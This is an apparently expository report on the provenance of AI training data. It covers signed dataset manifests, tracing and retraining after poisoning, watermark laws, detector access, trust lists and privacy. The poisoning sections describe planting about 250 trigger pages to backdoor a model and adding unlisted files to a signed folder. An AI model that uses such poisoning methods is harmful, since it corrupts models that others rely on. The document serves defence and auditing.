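Finding no mark gives a builder only weak evidence that an item is human-made. In the worked example, the chance that an item is machine-made is 40% before the check and 31% if the builder finds no mark. If coverage were 1%, the chance would fall only to 39.8%.

The opposite rule would treat any picture without a camera's credential as suspicious. Suppose 1% of human photographs have one and no machine-made pictures do. A picture without a credential then has a 40.2% chance of being machine-made, compared with 40% for any picture. If 90% of human photographs had credentials, the chance would be 87%, and the rule would start to be useful. It would still treat the beekeeper's photograph as suspicious if she had an older phone or her web host had compressed the file.

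IPTC hopes that people will eventually read a missing credential as a sign that content may not be trustworthy. Edwards worries that platforms might similarly start to treat a record of origin as proof of legitimacy when they moderate content. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a missing mark would be a fair reason for suspicion only if everyone marked all content, synthetic or not, and websites preserved the marks. The paper adds that this assumes a fairly centralised environment without adversaries, which doesn't describe the open web.

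An estimate can describe a single supplier. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, signs its daily news broadcasts, so a builder who gets the files directly from it can expect a credential on every one and has good reason to investigate a file without it. A copy of the same broadcast on a social platform would probably have no credential, and the builder could conclude nothing from its absence.

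## Recording the history of the dataset itself

Most items in a corpus carry no credential or watermark, but a builder can still record where each one came from and sign a record of the whole collection. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends content credentials for this purpose, as a way to "help prevent" data poisoning and tampering with training software and finished models.

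### A signed list of files

If a dataset is a single file, the curator can put the file's hash in a credential and sign the credential. Dataset formats usually have no place for an embedded credential, so it goes in a separate file beside the data.

For larger collections, the curator signs a list. Suppose a beekeeping association publishes 10,000 hive photographs for training a model to recognise diseases:

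1. The association sorts the photographs into three folders, with 8,000 for training and 1,000 each for testing and final evaluation.
2. For each folder, it lists every photograph's address and SHA-256 hash in a manifest, and signs it.
3. It lists the three manifests and their hashes in a top-level manifest, and signs that too.

Anyone who swaps a photograph would also have to change the list in the folder's manifest, which would break that manifest's signature. They could sign a new manifest, but its hash would no longer match the one in the top-level manifest. A trainer can therefore check the whole collection against one trusted signature, the one on the top-level manifest.

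Separate lists also help keep test material out of the training data, because a hash that appears in two lists means the same file is in both folders. The comparison won't find a resized copy or a second photograph of the same hive. C2PA suggests that analysts could use the partitions to prove that nobody cherry-picked the data. The manifest can confirm that an analyst has the right files, but the analyst would still have to study the photographs to check for cherry-picking.

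The specification requires addresses in the list to be relative to the manifest's location. This works for a collection the curator hosts, but not for CommonPool, whose images are on other people's websites. The curator of such a dataset could instead sign the list of links and image hashes as a single file.

Size is another constraint. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so a list of the 9.7 billion documents the Olmo 3 team had after deduplication would need about 310 gigabytes for the hashes alone. Builders normally pack many documents into each file, so they can hash the files instead, but they then need a separate index to find which file contains a particular web page.

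### What a valid signature leaves open

C2PA describes data poisoning as adding malicious data to a training set or modifying data already there. A signed manifest can reveal changes made to listed files after signing, such as when an employee alters a stored photograph, or when somebody buys an expired domain and replaces an image whose hash the curator had signed.

The curator's signature can't reveal poison that was already in the collection. Material from propaganda sites, planted comments and dishonest suppliers is there before the curator signs, so it passes every later check. The guidance therefore overstates the protection when it describes a model trained on protected data and software as ready to make "secure predictions". Signing can prevent only the use of data that was tampered with between signing and training, and only if the trainer runs the check.

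An attacker may be able to add files to a folder even after its manifest is signed. The manifest doesn't have to list everything in the folder, and C2PA warns that an adversary could exploit this without invalidating the signature. If someone adds 250 pictures to the association's training folder, all 8,000 listed photographs will still pass, and a training program that loads the whole folder will use 8,250. The program should load only the listed files, or stop when it finds an unlisted one.

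An attacker could also change the order in which the model trains on the data, which C2PA mentions as another form of poisoning. A plain list of hashes doesn't record that order. The builder can save the order separately, or save the random seed and the program that produced it.

### Whether anyone maintains or uses the guidance

C2PA had published the guidance by April 2023, when version 1.3 of its specification came out. A later edition added advice on fine-tuning and on successive versions of a model. Parts of the guidance are now out of date. It treats version 2.3 of SPDX, a format for software inventories, as current, although SPDX 3.0 came out in April 2024. It also recommends a label for AI-generated data that C2PA replaced in May 2025. One example uses SHA-1, an older hash method, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

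The specification still includes the signed list and mentions folders of training data as a use for it. But C2PA's 2026 guides focus on labelling AI content and helping organisations adopt credentials.

There is little sign that developers use the format for training data. The guidance cites one example, a demonstration from the AI video company Metaphysic with a single video in each partition. None of the large public corpora described so far appears to come with a signed C2PA manifest, though a laboratory could use one internally without announcing it.

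### Other formats for dataset records

Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has much wider support. It describes a dataset's files, structure and licence in a machine-readable form. According to Google Research's *Croissant*, the dataset platforms Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML agreed to support version 1.0. MLCommons (2026) announced version 1.1 in February, with machine-readable lineage and usage policies that software can enforce. The Open Data Institute (ODI) lists Common Crawl among the new adopters. Croissant has no built-in signature, so a builder can verify who wrote the description only if the file is signed by other means.

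The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, developed a set of fields for describing where data came from and how others may use it. In March 2025, the standards organisation OASIS announced that it would take over the work (OASIS, 2025). Its committee released a draft for public comment on 7 May 2026. OASIS's *Call for Participation* describes tags for whole databases, tables and individual columns, which would suit a bank's customer records better than a web crawl. OASIS also reports that Hugging Face's model cards, the pages that describe each model, have incorporated the Alliance's framework.

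SPDX 3.0 has a dataset profile with fields for how people collected and processed the data, its known biases and whether it contains sensitive personal information. It can also link a model to the datasets used to train and test it. C2PA points out that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker could change the hashes in them. It suggests signing the files with a content credential, which also works for a Croissant file.

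Two formats from software security, in-toto and SLSA, record a processing step instead of a finished collection. An in-toto attestation identifies an output by its hash and attaches a signed statement about it. SLSA defines a statement that lists the system, inputs and settings that produced the output. For a deduplication run, the statement could include the program's version and the hashes of the input and output files. At SLSA's higher levels, the system that ran the job signs the statement, which makes the history harder for one employee to forge.

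The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in 2025. The tool hashes all of a model's files and signs the list of hashes, so a user can detect a swapped file. The signature doesn't show what the developer trained the model on.

| Format | What it records | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA dataset manifest | Each listed file's address and hash | The curator who signs it |
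| Croissant 1.1 | Files, structure, licence, lineage and usage rules | The publisher or hosting platform, without a built-in signature |
| OASIS draft | Source, history and permitted use | The organisation that supplies the data |
| SPDX dataset profile | Collection, processing and links to models | The author of the record, who can sign it separately |
| SLSA statement in in-toto format | Inputs, settings and outputs of one step | The system that ran the step, at higher levels |
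| OpenSSF model signature | Hashes of a model's files | The model's publisher |

A builder may need several of these, such as Croissant to describe the corpus to other people and SLSA statements to connect each version to the one before. A signature on either doesn't prevent false entries, but it identifies who is responsible for them.

### What the security agencies recommend

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security*, joint advice with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice recommends a signed, append-only ledger, a record that people can add to but not rewrite. Whoever makes a change signs it, and each permanent change becomes a new entry. The program checks the database's certificate before every training run and stops for a full audit if the check fails.

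The ledger might have one entry for the beekeeper's photograph as downloaded, another for the resized copy and a third for the caption that a model wrote. If the captioning model later turned out to be faulty, the builder could find every caption it had written. Nobody could personally approve billions of entries, so an engineer would approve the program, which would then sign its output in batches.

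The agencies also want suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised material. This gives the customer somebody to hold responsible, but a supplier can honestly certify a corpus containing poisoned data that it hasn't discovered.

The agencies acknowledge that web crawls have no curator's original version to hash. They suggest trusting content that appears on many different websites, such as an image and its caption. This would make it harder to poison a dataset through a single site, but it would also reject the beekeeper's photograph, which appears only on her own site, and accept a comment that the mite remedy seller had posted on thousands of pages. NSA advises organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data to avoid it for now. That might be feasible for a hospital, but probably not for a language model developer.

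The agencies' advice to add enough clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples looks weaker than it did in May 2025. It would not have stopped the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted later that year, although it may still help against false claims.

### How records decay when people copy datasets

Auditors can use licences to measure how well dataset records survive copying, because they can often check a copy's licence against the creator's own page. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this for 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections, comparing the licences they found with the labels on three platforms.

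| Platform | No licence listed | Label too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

When the team searched for licences by hand, only about 30% of the datasets still had none. Many datasets therefore had a licence that was missing from the platform's record.

The figures for permissive labels include missing labels, because the team counted "unspecified" as more permissive than "non-commercial". A builder looking for datasets that Hugging Face labels as open to commercial use would have found 462. The team confirmed a commercial licence for 176 of them (38%), found no licence for 164, and found that 122 (26%) were for non-commercial or academic use only. Some of those 122 classifications are debatable, since the team treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence.

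Mahari and colleagues think many errors arose because uploaders mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. They also found that the original sources often disappeared from the record after several rounds of repackaging. Volunteers had to search about 500 academic papers to recover them. For defending against poisoning, lost sources matter more than lost licences, because a builder can't remove a bad source from a collection whose record lists only the collection it was repackaged from.

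Newer audits have followed records further downstream. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where an application used a model, the application's licence dropped restrictions that the model's licence had imposed.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether works labelled with permissive licences came with the required documents. Common permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people reuse a work if they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. Of 1,015 datasets labelled with such a licence, 96.5% lacked the full text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the software applications in the study, 74.2% had both, so the requirement isn't especially hard to meet.

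Even when a dataset had complete documents, only 27.6% of the models trained on it kept its copyright notice. That percentage is based on few cases, because about 23 of the 1,015 datasets (2.3%) had complete documents. Still, a copyright notice is short and the licence requires people to keep it, so a voluntary note about which web archive a page came from is unlikely to be kept more often.

### Tracing a poisoned source

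Suppose researchers discover that the mite remedy seller's site has 250 pages with a hidden trigger phrase. A builder with good records can work out which datasets and models the pages reached:

1. Search the index for the site's address, and save the hashes of its pages.
2. Search the deduplication records for copies of those pages under other sites' addresses.
3. Find every dataset version that contains any of these documents.
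4. Find every model trained on those versions, then everything made from those models.
5. Tell everyone who received an affected dataset or model. Publishing the hashes of the bad documents lets other people find exact copies without spreading the text.

The results might look like this:

| Item | What its record lists | Affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus 1 | Web archives up to March | No, because the site didn't exist yet |
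| Corpus 2 | Corpus 1 and archives from April to June | Yes, 250 pages |
| Corpus 3 | Corpus 2 after a stricter quality filter | Yes, 140 pages |
| Model A | Corpus 1 | No |
| Model B | Corpus 2 | Yes |
| Model C | Model B, fine-tuned on customer questions | Yes, through model B |
| Exercise set | Worked answers that model B wrote | Possibly |
| Model D | Corpus 1 and the exercise set | Possibly |

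Model D never trained on the seller's pages, so a search of its web data would miss the connection. A general preference for the remedy might show up in ordinary worked answers, though a backdoor with a rare trigger probably wouldn't. Experiments by Draganov and colleagues suggest that filters could fail to detect that preference.

C2PA's guidance is more useful for recording a dataset's history than for prevention. It recommends that a fine-tuned model's credential list both the original model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients. It also suggests a credential for each checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model), listing the previous checkpoint and the training data as ingredients. The builder could then follow these links from corpus 2 to model C with a simple search.

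Most public models lack such links. Jewitt and colleagues collected 152,246 Hugging Face models for their audit, mainly those that at least one user had liked. Only 39,942 (26%) could be connected to a named dataset, even counting datasets listed for their base models. The model pages gave 12,514 different dataset names, and the team couldn't match 19% of these to a dataset on the platform. A name alone is also too vague for a recall, because corpus 1 and corpus 2 might share it.

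### Retraining or removal

Deleting the seller's pages from corpus 2 protects future models but doesn't change model B. The builder should first test whether the trigger works. Corpus 3 has 140 poisoned pages. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 were too few to create a backdoor and 250 were enough, so a model trained on corpus 3 might or might not have one.

If the trigger works, the surest remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the model saw any poison, and train again on clean data. How much work this saves depends on where the poison was. If *n* poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training run, the first one appears on average after a fraction

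1 / (*n* + 1)

of the run. For 250 documents that is 0.4%, so the builder would have to repeat almost everything. If all the poison was in a later fine-tuning set, the builder could keep the base model and repeat only the fine-tuning.

A standard estimate of the arithmetic needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 32 billion parameters and a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's, this comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the run takes about 790,000 chip-hours and costs $1.6 million. Repeating a fine-tuning run on 100 million tokens would take about 13 chip-hours and cost less than $30. Staff time and testing would add to both costs, but the difference in cost is a good reason to save a checkpoint before each stage and keep especially careful records of late-stage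 data.

A builder who can't afford to retrain has weaker options. Further training on clean text may weaken the backdoor, as Souly and colleagues observed, but IARPA's researchers regard complete removal as unsolved. If the builder knows the trigger, a filter can block prompts that contain it, but this doesn't protect people who have already downloaded the model. DebugLM's source tags could help, but only if the builder used them during training. Withdrawing the model may be safer than any of these. Model C needs the same treatment as model B, since fine-tuning can leave an inherited backdoor in place.

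### How far an outsider can check

Suppose the developer announces that it has retrained model B without the seller's pages. To verify this, an outsider has to establish that the new corpus doesn't contain the pages, that the new model was trained on that corpus, and that the developer's service runs the new model.

If the corpus is public, as it is for Olmo 3, an outsider can search it. A developer that keeps its corpus secret could instead publish a commitment made with a hash tree. The developer would hash each document, then hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat this until one hash remains. It would sign and publish that hash before releasing the model. C2PA already uses hash trees for long videos.

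Later, the developer can prove that a document was on its list without revealing the other documents. For 9.7 billion documents, the proof needs at most 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte. To prove that a document was *not* on the list, the developer can sort the hashes and show the two adjacent ones that the missing hash would fall between. This works only for exact copies, and only if an auditor has confirmed that the whole list is in order.

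Proving that a model came from a particular corpus is harder. Model cards often describe the training data, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes the model card as a disclosure, not a verifiable credential, because nothing in it guarantees that the deployed model matches the description. Signing the card would not solve this, because a developer could sign a false one.

A cooperative developer could let an auditor repeat parts of the training. The auditor would start from a saved checkpoint, run the next stretch on the declared data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If 5% of the stretches had used undeclared data, repeating 59 stretches chosen at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one that had. Chips round slightly differently, so the results won't match exactly, and an auditor would be much more likely to notice a large undeclared dataset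 than 250 extra pages scattered through billions.

Hardware could also produce some of the evidence. C2PA's guidance allows a model's credential to include an attestation, a signed statement about the software and device that created the model. If the statement also covered the hashes of the training data and the finished model, an outsider checking what ran would have to trust the chip maker and the machine's security instead of the developer's word.

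Without the developer's help, outsiders can sometimes show that a model trained on a particular text, but they can rarely rule it out. A model that recites an unusual passage or a benchmark's canary string has almost certainly trained on it, but models can also train on text they don't recite. DFRLab therefore couldn't tell from its tests whether Meta had filtered out the pages that Llama 3.1 failed to reproduce. Testing for the seller's trigger has the same limit, because a model that ignores one phrase might respond to another.

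Someone who downloads a model can at least use an OpenSSF signature to confirm that the files are the ones the developer released. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website can't hash its files, so they couldn't tell from even a perfect audit of the retrained model whether the service had switched to it.

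## Settling who must mark, who may detect and who decides whom to trust

A corpus builder can keep careful records, but can't make a chatbot company mark its text, stop a website from deleting the mark or demand access to a detector. Lawmakers, AI companies and standards bodies decide these things, and they have mostly been concerned with problems other than the quality of training data. The EU, for example, requires marks to combat misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception.

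### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to mark the audio, images, video or text their systems generate in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The Act exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. A chatbot that corrects a beekeeper's grammar might therefore not have to mark the result, but one that writes the beekeeper's page on winter feeding must.

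The hobbyist has no duty to keep the mark. Article 50(4) requires professional users of AI to label deepfakes and some text about matters of public interest, but it wouldn't cover a hobbyist's page about bees.

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI gave providers that already had a system on the market until 2 December to comply (Council of the European Union, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the amendment's publication to 24 July, nine days before the duty began.

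Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Another firm, William Fry, notes that providers don't have to mark content generated before 2 August, so the law doesn't cover the machine-written pages already in web archives.

Fábrega and colleagues argue that companies are unlikely to mark their output without outside pressure, because marks may discourage people from using their products. They reviewed 43 bills and laws from the US and EU up to January 2025, of which only seven had passed.

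### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes how a provider can meet the marking duty. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign commit to several measures:

- They put two marks on pictures, audio, video and text in document formats such as PDF: signed metadata that records the AI origin, and a watermark.
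- They put a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, which can't carry metadata.
- They keep any metadata marks they recognise on files that users feed into their systems, and their terms of use forbid people to remove such marks on purpose.
- They offer a free detector for every kind of mark they use.

A provider may also keep fingerprints or logs of its output, but these aren't sufficient alone.

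By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the providers' section, according to the European Commission. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Adobe, Midjourney, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A company that offers its system in the EU without signing still has to mark its output. It can choose another method, though, and a corpus builder may then have trouble finding the marks. Signing doesn't prove compliance, because under the Council's text such codes give no presumption of conformity.

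The Code requires little of two groups that are important to corpus builders. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence only have to advise users, in the documentation, against removing metadata marks. Signatories that run online platforms or search engines are encouraged, but not required, to preserve metadata. A picture can therefore lose its credential when someone posts it, even if the generator did everything the Code requires.

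Google signed with reservations. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) warned that new rules could add complexity while the technology is still changing, and that too many overlapping labels could confuse people. The second objection applies mainly to visible labels. Corpus builders need machine-readable marks, which people don't see on screen.

### Platform duties in California and China

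California's law goes further than the EU's on platforms but doesn't cover text. It took effect in August 2026, and the legislature rewrote much of it on 30 September through SB 1000. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the law now covers every publicly accessible generator, not just those with more than a million monthly users. The hidden mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

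From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California must detect provenance data in the content they distribute, tell users about it and let them inspect it, LexBlog reports. The law also bars them from knowingly stripping this data where they can feasibly keep it. Both duties cover only data in widely adopted formats. Under the original law, a generator could therefore comply by using a mark that no platform had to read, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). SB 1000 closes this gap by requiring generators to use marks that work with the standard formats.

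If platforms comply, a builder who collects pictures from them in 2027 should find many more credentials than reporters did when they tested eight platforms in 2025. TechInformed puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. That is small for a large platform, although many violations could add up.

Open models remain a weak point. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning, and the licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But providers don't have to look for such cases, and the rule doesn't apply to people who download a model anonymously.

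China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible label on content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms have to check the metadata and label a post as AI-generated if the metadata records it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds traces of generation. The rules also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter or forge a label.

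A corpus builder could learn from these three groups. The Chinese labels preserve the kind of evidence behind each decision, whereas most filters treat content as either marked or unmarked. A visible label in text, such as "generated by AI" at the end of a chatbot's answer, also survives text extraction, and anyone can search for it without a key, though it is very easy to delete.

California's SB 1000, by contrast, dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label, partly because the bill's author feared that people would assume unlabelled content was authentic.

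| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that needs a machine-readable mark | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Text files, images, audio and video |
| Visible label | Required from professional users for deepfakes and some public-interest text | No longer required of generators | Required on content that could mislead |
| Duty on platforms to read or keep marks | None in Article 50(2); encouraged in the Code | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, since September 2025 |
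| Public detector | Free, but the Code allows limits for text | Free, for images, audio and video | No general duty |

From 2028, California will also require makers of cameras and other recording devices to include provenance data in their output by default, which should increase the supply of marked human work. This could eventually help a builder more than marks on AI pictures do, because a missing camera credential would become better evidence that a picture did not come from a camera.

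### What developers must disclose about their data

Marking rules cover a model's outputs. Separate rules require developers to describe the training data, which could help an outsider trace a poisoned source.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's July 2025 template calls for the names of large public datasets and a list of the top 10% of the web domains the developer scraped, ranked by amount of content. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. California's training data law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026 and requires a high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources or owners, their approximate size, the collection period and any use of synthetic data.

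A list of domains could answer some questions that DFRLab couldn't settle by testing a model. A site with 40,000 archived articles, like the Pravda network's English-language one, should appear on the list of any developer that scraped it in full. The seller of the mite remedy would be harder to find if she posted comments on other people's sites or spread her pages over many small domains, which would probably fall below the cut-off.

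Neither law requires hashes, dataset versions or a record of which models used which data. The summaries can help people decide whom to ask, but they lack the detail needed to carry out a recall.

### Detector access for corpus builders

For pictures, audio and video, a builder can use the same detectors as everyone else. The Code requires signatories to let the public use their detectors if the public may see the content. Only providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge, and only for unusually heavy use.

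Free access can still come with a limit on the number of requests. The Code rules out such limits only for certain users, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, universities, independent researchers and civil society groups, and commercial AI developers aren't among them.

Because text watermarks are less reliable, providers may let only verified experts with a legitimate need use text detectors. The Code gives much the same list of examples. The list isn't exhaustive, so a provider could admit an AI developer, but it doesn't have to. The Allen Institute might qualify as a research organisation because it is a non-profit laboratory, while a start-up doing the same work on the same web archive might not.

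The Code justifies the restriction by citing the risk of misleading or low-confidence results. That reason is much weaker for refusing a corpus builder, who can tolerate a few errors, than for refusing a teacher with a single suspicious essay.

Providers must also guard against people who use a detector to defeat the watermark. Experiments by Milis and colleagues suggest that bulk access would add little to this risk if the detector returned only yes or no, without token scores. Providers should still check who their bulk users are. They should also run the detector themselves, because anyone who stole the secret key from distributed software could forge marks.

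Another risk is that submitting the text reveals what a builder is training on. The selection of web pages is private even though the pages themselves are public, and the corpus may also include licensed books or private conversations. A builder that sent its finished corpus to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would be showing it to three competitors. Signatories must delete submitted content straight after the test and may not use it for their own purposes, apart from narrow exceptions such as security. The Code also encourages detectors that need only a derivative of the text from which nobody can recover the meaning. Until such detectors exist, a builder could submit the unfiltered web archive, which anyone can download, and withhold its private sources.

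Volume is another obstacle. Testing ten billion documents at 1,000 a second would take 116 days with each provider's detector. If 20 developers each asked for this, every provider would do nearly the same work 20 times.

Shared filtering would avoid the repetition. Common Crawl could arrange for each provider to test every new archive once, and could then publish the results with the pages. Each provider would have to test 2.16 billion pages a month, or about 830 a second. Small builders would get the same information as large ones, and no provider would learn which pages any builder kept.

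Published results would help attackers too. The seller of the mite remedy could post a thousand versions of a page and see a month later which ones the detectors flagged. But she could avoid detection sooner by using a model that adds no watermark. False positives are a more serious objection. If a quarter of the pages are machine-written and the false positive rate is one in a million, each provider would wrongly flag about 1,600 human pages per archive, and those pages might then disappear from every corpus at once. A shared service would need a way for authors to challenge a result, and builders should treat a flag as evidence rather than automatically delete the page.

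Builders should keep proof of the detection results, whichever arrangement they use. Signatories must let users download a signed result that contains a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and the time. A builder could store that result with the dataset record and later show what the detector reported before training began.

### Who controls the trust list

A builder who wants to favour signed content must decide whose signatures count, and most will probably start with C2PA's trust list. C2PA's steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies know the technology well, but they also build generators, run platforms or train models, so they have competing interests.

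The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* found in mid-2025 that the public knew very little about who managed the trust list or what an applicant had to do to get on it. C2PA's conformance programme, which opened that June, partly answers this criticism with formal requirements and a public directory of accepted products, but it doesn't change who makes the decisions. California's law gives those decisions more weight, because it only requires platforms to read formats from an established standards body, and C2PA's is the obvious candidate.

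Private companies have run trust lists for web browsers for decades, so private control isn't necessarily a problem. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, discusses new certificate issuers in public before it accepts them, and browser makers have dropped large issuers after repeated failures. C2PA could adopt both practices. It could also publish its reasons for each removal and let those removed appeal to people who don't work for its members.

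The browser lists also show how politics can affect access. In 2022, sanctions and company withdrawals left many Russian websites unable to renew certificates from Western issuers. Russia set up a state issuer, but the major browsers did not add it to their lists. Something similar could happen with content credentials, cutting off independent Russian journalists along with state media.

Builders can reduce their dependence on C2PA by keeping their own trust list, but they then have to make the same judgements about whom to trust. Outsiders can examine those judgements only if the builder publishes the list. It would also help to keep one list of issuers whose signatures are technically sound and another of signers whose content deserves extra weight, since even a propaganda site can have a technically sound signature.

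### Authors without certificates

Most writers and photographers can't sign their work with an accepted certificate, and some have good reasons not to. One camera maker planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets, under a separate licence. The World Privacy Forum warns that honest work can look untrustworthy if it has no credential or carries a signature from an unknown issuer. A researcher who tested credentials during an election observation mission expected warnings about unlisted certificates to confuse people and cause distrust.

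Nobody seems to have published a count of certificates by language or country, but a made-up corpus shows how quickly a small difference can grow. Suppose it has 90 million pages in a widely spoken language and 10 million in a less spoken one. At first, authors sign 5% of the pages in the larger language and 0.5% in the smaller one. Later, both rates rise tenfold, to 50% and 5%.

| How the builder treats signed pages | Small language's share at first | Small language's share later |
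|---|---|---|
| No preference | 10% | 10% |
| Includes each signed page seven times | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Admits only signed pages | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Favouring signed pages in training data does little harm to a small language while such pages are rare. The harm grows as credentials spread, unless the share of pages signed in that language catches up with the share in larger ones. A builder could prevent this harm by first fixing each language's share of the data, then favouring signed pages only within each language.

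This doesn't protect the range of views within a language. State media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur text in one large web corpus, as an earlier section described. If those outlets signed all their pages, other authors signed 1% of theirs, and the builder included each signed page seven times, the state's share would rise to 59%. Governments and large publishers can pay for certificates and staff to manage them. An exile with a blog may not be able to, and may not want a record that ties her name to her writing.

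Free certificates would help with the cost. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, made them standard for websites by checking automatically that an applicant controls a domain. But the seller of the mite remedy also controls her domain, so she would get a certificate as easily as the beekeeper. Issuers could keep her out by asking for identity papers or investigating applicants, but this would also exclude more of the honest authors. A cheap certificate links the pages of one signer, which helps when somebody discovers a problem later, but it isn't a reason to trust the first page.

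Governments can also use source rules to remove views deliberately. China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical document from 2024, tells developers not to use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, which includes incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. Dropping a whole source is an efficient way to remove poisoned data, as the Pravda network showed, but it works just as well for excluding a newspaper that a government dislikes.

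### Privacy objections and the replies

Credentials can help builders trace attackers, but governments can also use them to trace journalists. In its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, the human rights organisation WITNESS warned that authentication tools could expose people to surveillance, and that others might disbelieve footage from anyone who couldn't use the tools or was afraid to. WITNESS has since argued that credentials should show how people and machines made something, without requiring anyone to reveal their identity.

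The World Privacy Forum's broader objection is that a credential can contain precise coordinates, times, the camera model and a map of each object's distance from the lens. Readers may see only a short label, but every company that handles the file can collect the rest automatically. C2PA acknowledges much of this in its study of possible harms. The study describes a scenario in which a government issues certificates to all its citizens, requires them on media posted online, and uses the signatures to suppress speech or persecute journalists.

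In response, C2PA removed statements about identified people from its core specification in January 2024, and a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), took over that work a month later. C2PA also recommends in its guidance that products get consent before collecting data, and its format lets people redact details such as location. One of the specification's drafters told the World Privacy Forum that most demonstrations of forged content reflected faulty products, perhaps built on old versions, and that critics should judge the specification separately.

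These replies are reasonable but incomplete. C2PA can't force a product to follow its privacy guidance, and a photographer at risk depends on the product to do so. Even with redaction, nobody can remove the list of editing actions, and the credential records each redaction. Moving identity to another group makes it optional in the core format but doesn't stop a platform or a government from demanding it.

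For corpus builders, the conflict is smaller than it first appears, because a mark that identifies the generator is enough to keep out unlabelled synthetic content without naming anyone. The Code encourages providers to record the AI system, the company and the time, and discourages including private information. Identity matters mainly when a builder wants to trust a person or organisation, or to find an attacker's other work. Even then, a stable pseudonym may be enough, since it lets the builder link pages from the same signer without knowing who the signer is.

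Builders can create a privacy problem by preserving every credential. A public dataset with a million intact manifests might let anyone search for photographs taken near a particular house. It is safer to publish only the signer, source type and validation result, and to remove names and locations unless the people concerned have agreed to their release. Outsiders then can't repeat the signature check, so the builder could keep the original files under restricted access for auditors.

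### Credentials that refuse training

People can also use a credential to tell builders to stay away. CAWG's training and data mining assertion lets a person allow, forbid or set conditions on four uses:

| Entry | What it covers | Example with the hive photograph |
|---|---|---|
| cawg.data_mining | Extracting data to find patterns | Comparing hive designs across a million photographs |
| cawg.ai_inference | Giving the content to a trained model to get a result | Asking a model to write a caption |
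| cawg.ai_training | Training a model that doesn't generate content | Teaching a classifier to recognise hive diseases |
| cawg.ai_generative_training | Training a model that could generate content | Training an image generator |

The beekeeper could help researchers detect diseases without contributing to an image generator. The inference entry is easy to overlook, but it covers quality classifiers and captioning models, so a builder who wants to respect a refusal must read the credential before running either.

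CAWG's assertion states a preference and can't block a download. Its legal force depends on where and how someone uses the work. EU copyright law lets rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining in a machine-readable way, with an exception for scientific research by certain institutions. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. A separate 2025 EU code for these models covers robots.txt and metadata attached to individual works, provided the method is an accepted standard or rights holders use it widely. Whether the assertion qualifies may therefore depend on how many people adopt it.

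If a platform strips the credential from the beekeeper's photograph, the refusal it carries is lost too. A builder who finds that copy sees no objection and may use it in good faith, while a builder who finds the original has to leave it out. Builders who read credentials most carefully therefore lose the most data by respecting refusals. Builders could reduce this unfairness by recovering lost credentials through watermarks or fingerprints, or by applying a refusal to every copy they recognise.

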